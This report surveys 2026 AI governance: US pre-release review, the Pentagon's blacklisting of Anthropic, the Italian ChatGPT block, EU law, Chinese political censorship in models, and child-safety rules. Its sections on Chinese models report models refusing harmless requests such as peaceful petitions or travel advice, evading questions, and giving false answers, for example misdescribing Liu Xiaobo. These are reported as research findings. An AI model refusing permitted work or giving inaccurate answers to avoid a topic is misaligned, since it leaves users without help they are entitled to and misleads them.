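The government argues that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. That seems hard to reconcile with Constantin's report in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the report may have been wrong. The government also argues that the partner names come from confidential customer lists that labs submitted. That is a reasonable ground for hiding the names, but it does not explain why the criteria for choosing partners must also be secret.

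The draft order does little to settle the question of legal authority. It reportedly includes a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on what the law allows. That discussion might identify a statute, but the published order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Just Security describes the published order as resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. A programme that could stop a release would need much more legal authority than a purely voluntary one, which needs little.

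The dates of the messages suggest that review continued after GPT-5.6. That model needed no partner list after July 9, yet officials were still clearing partners for a covered model on September 17. Some of the messages may concern Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still negotiating access for its Glasswing partners in July. Others may concern GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which was out by early September. The index doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't match a message to a release.

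OpenAI chose to slow Astra's release, so the delay does not show that the government held the model back. Officials may have reviewed it while OpenAI was strengthening the safeguards, and a review that runs alongside a lab's own tests need not add any delay. Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the last message in the index, so the index does not show whether Anthropic had to get officials' approval for its partners.

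Before Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its future models. That promise resembles the executive order's request to every lab, but Anthropic made it while one of its main products was offline. Google was in a more comfortable position because it saw the draft and had a place at the August meeting without first having a model recalled or a launch cut back.

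The quality of the testing is also unknown. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear it could let politics or industry lobbying soften the findings. Outsiders cannot check whether that happens while the results stay secret.

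### Is it a licence?

A licensing system usually requires companies to get permission to sell something, lets an authority refuse it, and penalizes those who sell without it. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now has the equivalent of all three, because it sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a lab may release a model to everyone. In its view, these steps amount to licensing only when taken together.

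The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence that labs need the government's permission to release a model. OpenAI had the launch ready, waited when the government asked, and announced a date once officials agreed. The evidence that labs would be penalized for skipping the review is less direct. The order against Anthropic showed that the government could take a model offline within hours, and Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns come up later. A lab might reasonably take part because of that risk alone, even if nobody threatened it.

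Critics of the system come from different political camps. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, has argued that the country has had an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The Center, on the left, worries most about favouritism, and gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democrats'. Nothing in the index suggests this has happened, but voters would have trouble finding out if it did, because the partner list is secret.

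The White House's order denies creating a licensing system, and officials call the framework voluntary. Cairncross told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. He wants a flexible arrangement in which labs and the government share information. Axios' source attributed the GPT-5.6 request to the model's unusual ability and denied that the administration was suddenly intervening more heavily.

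Review before release looks voluntary in the order's text but more like licensing in the government's conduct. The text lets a lab ignore the framework and release its model, but neither of the labs that officials approached in June did anything like that. The clearest evidence that review is voluntary would be a lab declining it, releasing a covered model and facing no consequences. A refusal by officials to allow a release would be equally strong evidence of licensing, because OpenAI's experience shows only that they can delay a release by two weeks. On present evidence, "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is less certain that it describes every frontier release since.

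Some critics consider the system too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order built much of what a workable regime needs but failed to make it mandatory. A mandatory system would bind reckless labs as well as cooperative ones. It could also be fairer to labs than the current arrangement if it had published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

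De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but objects to the unpublished criteria. She points out that the government has long had to balance secrecy and openness in export controls. For encryption products, it published the key lengths that triggered the controls, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but kept its own assessment methods secret. A similar threshold for AI would be harder to write, because hacking ability has no single measure like key length. It would also need frequent revision, as Cairncross warned. But labs could read it, unlike the seven pages of July 31, which most labs cannot see.

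## Can government pressure make a lab loosen its restrictions?

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for restricting its models too much, three months before the Commerce Department cut off access to the lab's Fable 5 model as too dangerous. The Pentagon's pressure partly worked. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on what the military could do with Claude, but it refused to drop two and lost its place on military systems. There is no evidence that this pressure loosened restrictions on the models the public uses.

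### What the Pentagon wanted removed

Military users already had a less restricted Claude than the public did. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. The Defense Department had used these models since March 2025. Claude Gov has a monitor that only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, while the public Claude has safeguards that can block a request. Claude Gov's customers also accepted a looser usage policy in their contracts. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations, while the public model released that June still blocked our programmer's request for a single exploit.

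The policy kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks but kept the two bans. No contract followed, so the concessions may never have taken effect.

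Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he objected that legislators had not written the law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from data brokers and have a model turn them into a profile of everyone in a city, and a clause permitting all lawful uses would allow this.

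Anthropic had earlier made a change for a government agency without being threatened. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court record describes a fix for the agency and mentions no change for the public.

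### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the lab until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

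Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant a company that made army boots and used Claude for payroll would have to give up either its military business or Claude.

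The formal designation is dated March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the department, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close". Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with Michael's memo from two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat.

Federal employees lost access first. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury dropped it within a week, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme told its teams to pause work that used it. The campaign was meant to make Claude less restricted, but it left many officials unable to use Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The lab estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. Lin suspended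 the measures on March 26.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain how the laws differ.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
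|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling in 2026 | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation and related agency actions | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

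The appeals court found the manipulation in Claude's training, because training the model to decline certain tasks changes what the product does. The majority read the second law as requiring no bad motive. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

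By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The remaining risk was that a future model would arrive with an unwelcome refusal trained into it. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, which should catch common refusals but perhaps not one that appears only in rare circumstances.

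The majority's reading of "manipulate" covers a great deal of ordinary software. National Law Review warns that a company able to cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the word to subversive or deceptive acts like the sabotage listed beside it.

The decision may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

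Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon was close in September to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's court victory in California could not prevent this because Judge Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers. Civilian agencies may still use Claude.

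### Coercion and retaliation

The First Amendment limits officials' power to threaten a company over its speech beforehand (coercion) or punish it afterwards (retaliation).

The leading case on informal coercion is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, from 1963. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited them. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, although no court had found them obscene. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that its threats amounted to censorship.

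In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that principle to pressure through a third party. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may still criticise a company or try to persuade it. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

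Hegseth's ultimatum was plainly a threat, but it was less obviously aimed at speech, because he wanted Anthropic to accept a contract term. The government argued that no speech was involved. Lin, citing *Vullo*, rejected that argument because Anthropic had explained and defended its limits in public as well as in the negotiations. Her ruling protects the lab's arguments for its restrictions but does not give it a constitutional right to impose them. A lab that refused the same term without explanation would have a weaker claim.

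To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech was a cause of that action. Both courts accepted the first two points but disagreed about the third.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating in January 2026 after Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons. Officials acted only when he refused the clause. The majority concluded that officials had punished the refusal and gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling".

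Lin reasoned similarly about the restrictions, which had been in place for about two years while the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the press reported the dispute. She also relied on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk.

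The timing doesn't show whether the department acted because of the refusal or the public quarrel, since both came to a head in the same week. Michael's memo is better evidence because it gives the department's own reasons and mentions both the contract terms and the publicity. The memo supports Lin's view that speech was a substantial motive, but it doesn't show that the department would have kept Claude if Amodei had refused in private. The government insists it would have seen the same risk in that case.

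The breadth of the measures also supports Lin's reading. Concern about weapons software cannot explain a ban at the housing finance regulator or on contractors' unrelated purchases. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower order that covered only the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a contractual motive is more plausible for that order.

### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in principles published on July 8, OpenAI said its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's stated limits include one more than Anthropic had asked for.

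The department may have accepted these limits because of how they were written. A contract that bans only surveillance that is already illegal places no new restriction on the buyer. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even where no law did. OpenAI's short summary does not show which kind of ban it obtained. In a memo to his staff, Amodei described the reported safeguards as "safety theater".

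Lin offers the other explanation, that officials objected more to a company's public defiance than to the limits themselves. If Lin is right, a lab that avoided a public dispute could have obtained much the same terms.

Less is clear about Google and xAI (the lab behind Grok), which also won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Hegseth's January memorandum requires the lawful-use clause in any new contract with either lab, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Google had removed one obstacle in February 2025 by dropping a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. No known government demand prompted that change.

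These terms all concern what the military may do with a model, and they don't give ordinary users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok any new abilities. A lab can keep government use apart from public use, as with Claude Gov, which is a separate model with its own usage policy for government customers.

### The order against "woke AI"

Labs have more difficulty keeping the government's model separate from the public's when the government objects to a model's opinions, because they usually train one general model for everybody. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means a model should not favour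 what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It also means developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A lab that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose its contract, and it must then pay to remove the model. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the principles. Agencies are to ask vendors for documents such as the usage policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

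Unlike China's content rules, the order does not cover what a lab offers the public. It could still affect the public if a lab found it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

No documented change in a model's behaviour can be traced to the order. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than its earlier models, by the lab's own measure. But GPT-5 came out two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of its training. Labs also have commercial reasons to avoid sounding partisan. To show that the order had an effect, researchers would need to ask models from before and after it the same political questions, then find evidence, such as an internal document, that the order caused any difference.

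An agency that specifies what it wants from a model it is buying is acting like any other customer. If officials withheld contracts to punish a lab for what its public chatbot said about the president, that would look much more like *Vullo*.

### Should a supplier decide?

The Pentagon's case starts from the same right to choose what it buys. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but that Lin underrated the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. During a missile attack, there might be no time for a phone call. Judge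 Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, worried that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, the limits on American weapons would depend on which company won the contract.

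Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning from the company that had tested the product, which a sensible buyer would want to hear. The department can also choose another supplier without stopping other companies from using Anthropic. Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

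The case for deferring to elected officials is strongest when those officials have set a rule. Where Congress has not legislated, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the department's lawyers, and Amodei complained that Congress had not legislated on surveillance. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute could set the same limits for every lab's models, so the military would not have to ask a company for permission.

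## How do laws on privacy, content and children change what labs offer?

Labs usually know in advance about general laws on privacy, political content and children, but the wording is often vague, and a lab that misreads it may face a fine or lose access to a market. Labs have therefore often restricted more than the text of a law requires, because a broad limit is cheaper to build than a precise one and easier to defend to a regulator.

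### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante suspected that OpenAI had processed people's data unlawfully, found nothing in place to keep children out, and was concerned about a bug that had let some users see the titles of another user's chats.

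The order temporarily limited what OpenAI could do with data about people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The order did not explicitly ban the chatbot, but a chatbot can hardly answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI had little choice. Its position resembled Anthropic's in June 2026, except that OpenAI needed to know only where its users were, so it could block one country and keep serving the rest.

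OpenAI did not fight the order in public. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, the company wrote on April 6 and 7 to offer its cooperation and to ask for the limit to be lifted. The regulator then published its conditions in a notice, the Garante's *ChatGPT*, and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet the main ones. Apart from age checks, they were:

- a notice, readable before anyone signs up, that explains how OpenAI uses personal data;
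- a new legal basis for training on users' data, either their consent or the company's "legitimate interest";
- a simple way to object to that use, open also to people who had never used ChatGPT;
- a way to correct false statements about a person, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible.

The last condition allowed for the fact that a lab cannot find and edit a false sentence about someone in a model's weights the way a newspaper can in an article. OpenAI offered erasure, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also expanded its privacy policy, linked to the policy from the sign-up page and created a form for keeping chats out of training.

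ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after the block began. By then OpenAI had opened its opt-out form to all European users, and the Garante said that some of the new information had also reached people outside Europe (ANSA (2023)). This was more than an Italian authority could demand, but OpenAI had its own interest in doing it, because GDPR applies across the EU and regulators in several other countries were opening investigations.

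In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches around ChatGPT's launch, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with GDPR. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, and EU rules generally give the lead on a continuing violation to the regulator in the country where a company has its European base. No other European authority had issued a final decision about the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

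OpenAI's product changes outlasted the fine. According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but the timing is good evidence, since OpenAI launched without the changes and made them within weeks of losing a national market.

### What did the block cost programmers?

When Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers there lost access overnight, while those in neighboring Austria kept it. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the block to measure how ChatGPT affected programmers' productivity. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it.

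Their method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all four countries alike:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

If activity fell by two points in Italy and by two points elsewhere, perhaps because Easter was near, the estimated effect would be zero. The method assumes that activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as elsewhere if Italians had kept ChatGPT.

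On an average day, about 23% of the users did some productive work that GitHub recorded. The block's estimated effect on that share was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. The plausible range, from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1, rules out a large drop in the number of people working but not a small one.

Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs and tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced users had been losing time on faulty ChatGPT answers that they could not easily recognise as wrong, but concede that the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

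Some Italians looked for a way around the block. On its first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 percentage points above the level the researchers would have expected without it, on Google's relative scale. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Because searches don't show actual use, the researchers also counted users of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed. Because some Italians regained access, the study probably understates the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

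An earlier draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect, a fall in output of about 50% in the first two business days. The figure covered only software releases, which are rare, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their daily chance of publishing a release was about 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The draft found no significant effect on broader measures of their work, or on users without an affiliation. The 2024 paper replaced this draft, and the 50% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of lost productivity.

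The loss looks more real over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. In Italy, productivity, measured by new projects and contributed code, fell by 6.4%, and the use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

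Both results could be right. A beginner without ChatGPT might finish simple work faster in the first week and then get stuck on something harder in the third. But a longer window also picks up more effects unrelated to ChatGPT, such as national holidays, so the 6.4% is not necessarily more accurate. Neither study is much of a guide to 2026, because most Italians who lost the chatbot had used it for a few months at most, and GitHub's own coding assistant stayed available. A team that hands whole tasks to an AI agent would probably lose much more.

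### Which European laws hold products back?

Companies that delay an AI product in Europe often blame regulation in general, but three quite different kinds of law can be responsible.

Privacy law has the longest record of changing what labs offer. In June 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta resumed in May 2025, after nearly a year, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on what the model could reveal. The same regulator took X to court in August 2024 for using public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using them permanently. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has kept a ban on DeepSeek's service because the Chinese lab did not engage with its demands.

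The Meta and X cases restricted training but did not forbid either company from offering a chatbot. Meta nevertheless said in June 2024 that it could not yet launch its assistant in Europe, because the product would be second-rate without local data. It launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before the training resumed, so the delay was partly Meta's choice.

Apple's delay came from competition law. In June 2024 it said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU customers because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. iPhone owners in the US got the first features in October 2024, and those in the EU got them the following spring. Macs in the EU had them from the start. Privacy law cannot explain the difference because it covers both devices, whereas the Act's platform rules covered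 the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple's critics could still reply that the Act required it to open its features to competitors, not to withhold them.

Delays are harder to attribute to the third law, the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. When Meta declined in July 2024 to release its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, it cited an unpredictable regulatory environment. Press reports at the time attributed the problem to GDPR. Few of Meta's complaints had named the AI Act by then, and because the Act was not yet in force, it could at most have made Meta more cautious.

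Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then request that a lab meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A lab that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

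These powers could take a model away from Europeans as completely as Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 from everyone, but the procedure is very different. The Act sets out the grounds in advance, allows for a structured dialogue before a request, and lets a lab challenge a fine in the EU's highest court. These safeguards make a 90-minute ultimatum unlikely, but they could also make the Commission too slow if a model suddenly turned out to be dangerous.

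### China's rules on political content

China's government requires labs to control what their models produce. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the government's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use it. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS.

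The regulator also checks services after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies had strengthened their filters and were blocking politically sensitive material more accurately. The Measures do not list forbidden questions, so each lab has to work out where the limits are.

To see the result, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. The questions covered events and people that the government is known to have censored, along with some milder topics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

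| Model | Origin | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five versions of GPT and Llama | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing, which is harder for users to notice. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

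Comparing models from different labs can mislead because the models differ in many other ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore changed only the place in each request. For example, a user might ask for help with a lawful, peaceful petition in Beijing, in Washington or in an invented town. The four Chinese models they tested were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

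| Where the activity takes place | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for the same petition in a Chinese city it referred the user to official channels. General caution does not explain this difference, because a generally cautious model would treat the two governments alike.

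The Chinese models also refused more than the Measures' wording seems to require. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, averaged over all three kinds of place, and 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. Three of the models could tell the two kinds of activity apart when asked to classify them, and they recognised 95% of the critical requests as harmless in that sense, but still refused many of them. DeepSeek also refused when Pan and Xu asked for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

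Labs have a reason to restrict more than the law requires, because a regulator may penalize them for allowing a forbidden answer, while turning away a tourist risks only annoying the tourist.

### Rules or training data?

The refusals might result from gaps in the training data rather than a deliberate choice by the labs. Chinese models learn partly from Chinese text, from which censors have been removing material for decades, so a model may have little to say about a protest because it has read little about it. Pan and Xu checked for this in three ways.

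They first asked the same questions in English. If Chinese text were the main cause, the models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse somewhat more, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the extra refusals for requests about China shrank by about 42 percentage points when they asked in Chinese, partly because the models evaded in a different way. In Chinese, 23% of political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English, so a count of refusals alone would miss them.

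The second test used 30 milder questions, on which the rules should matter less but a model's general habits should still show. The gap was much smaller. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found something similar with a broad range of social questions. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of them in English, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

The third test was release date. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least. But one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the result equally well.

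Better evidence comes from the systems around the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics through its programming interface, and sometimes received an error message, "Content Exists Risk", instead of an answer. Gaps in training data can leave a model without information on a topic, but they can't make a server return that error, so somebody at DeepSeek must have built a filter.

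Researchers have also retrained copies of the open-weight model R1 on uncensored answers to the suppressed questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that the copies refused less and kept their ability to reason. This suggests that many refusals were learned behavior that further training could change. Because the retraining also supplied answers, the result doesn't show how much the original model knew.

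The law still leaves labs a good deal of freedom. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. QwQ clearly refused 13 of them. The two labs work under the same Measures and probably train on much of the same Chinese text, so neither the rules nor the text explains the difference. One possible reason is that the Measures cover services offered to the public in China, so a lab can comply by filtering its own service while leaving the published weights relatively open. Liu and colleagues encountered such a filter on Alibaba's hosted Qwen. QwQ may also have given evasive or official answers that do not count as clear refusals.

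American models refused 23% of the requests set in China, although no Chinese law binds them. They may have picked up the censors' habits from text, or the refusals may be meant to protect a user who could be arrested for organising a petition. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a related pattern in tests it ran from Australia on ten commercial models. According to Fortune (2026), American models sometimes behaved as though the speech laws of countries such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia applied to users elsewhere.

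Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 points in the Chinese models and by 23 in the American ones. If the 23 points reflect causes that all the models share, something particular to Chinese labs accounts for roughly the other 39. Training data could explain some of that difference, but given the filters and the regulator's campaign, deliberate compliance very likely explains most of it. Pan and Xu are more cautious and stress that their study does not prove a causal link.

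This also happens in Russia. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer when asked in Russian.

### Children and age checks

The lack of age checks was one of the Garante's first complaints about ChatGPT. For the relaunch in Italy, new users had to declare that they were over 18, and existing users had to enter their age. Because children can pass such a check by entering a false birth date, the Garante also demanded a plan for real age verification by September 30, 2023, which would exclude children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent.

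In the United States, pressure first came from lawsuits. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025, the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children.

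California legislators followed with SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

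The law doesn't ban minors from companion chatbots, and it doesn't oblige a company to find out who is a minor. Companies have gone further on both points:

- Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and did so the following month. Teenagers could still use the site to make things such as videos and stories.
- OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the hours when the person is active, and then limits content such as violent or romantic role play.
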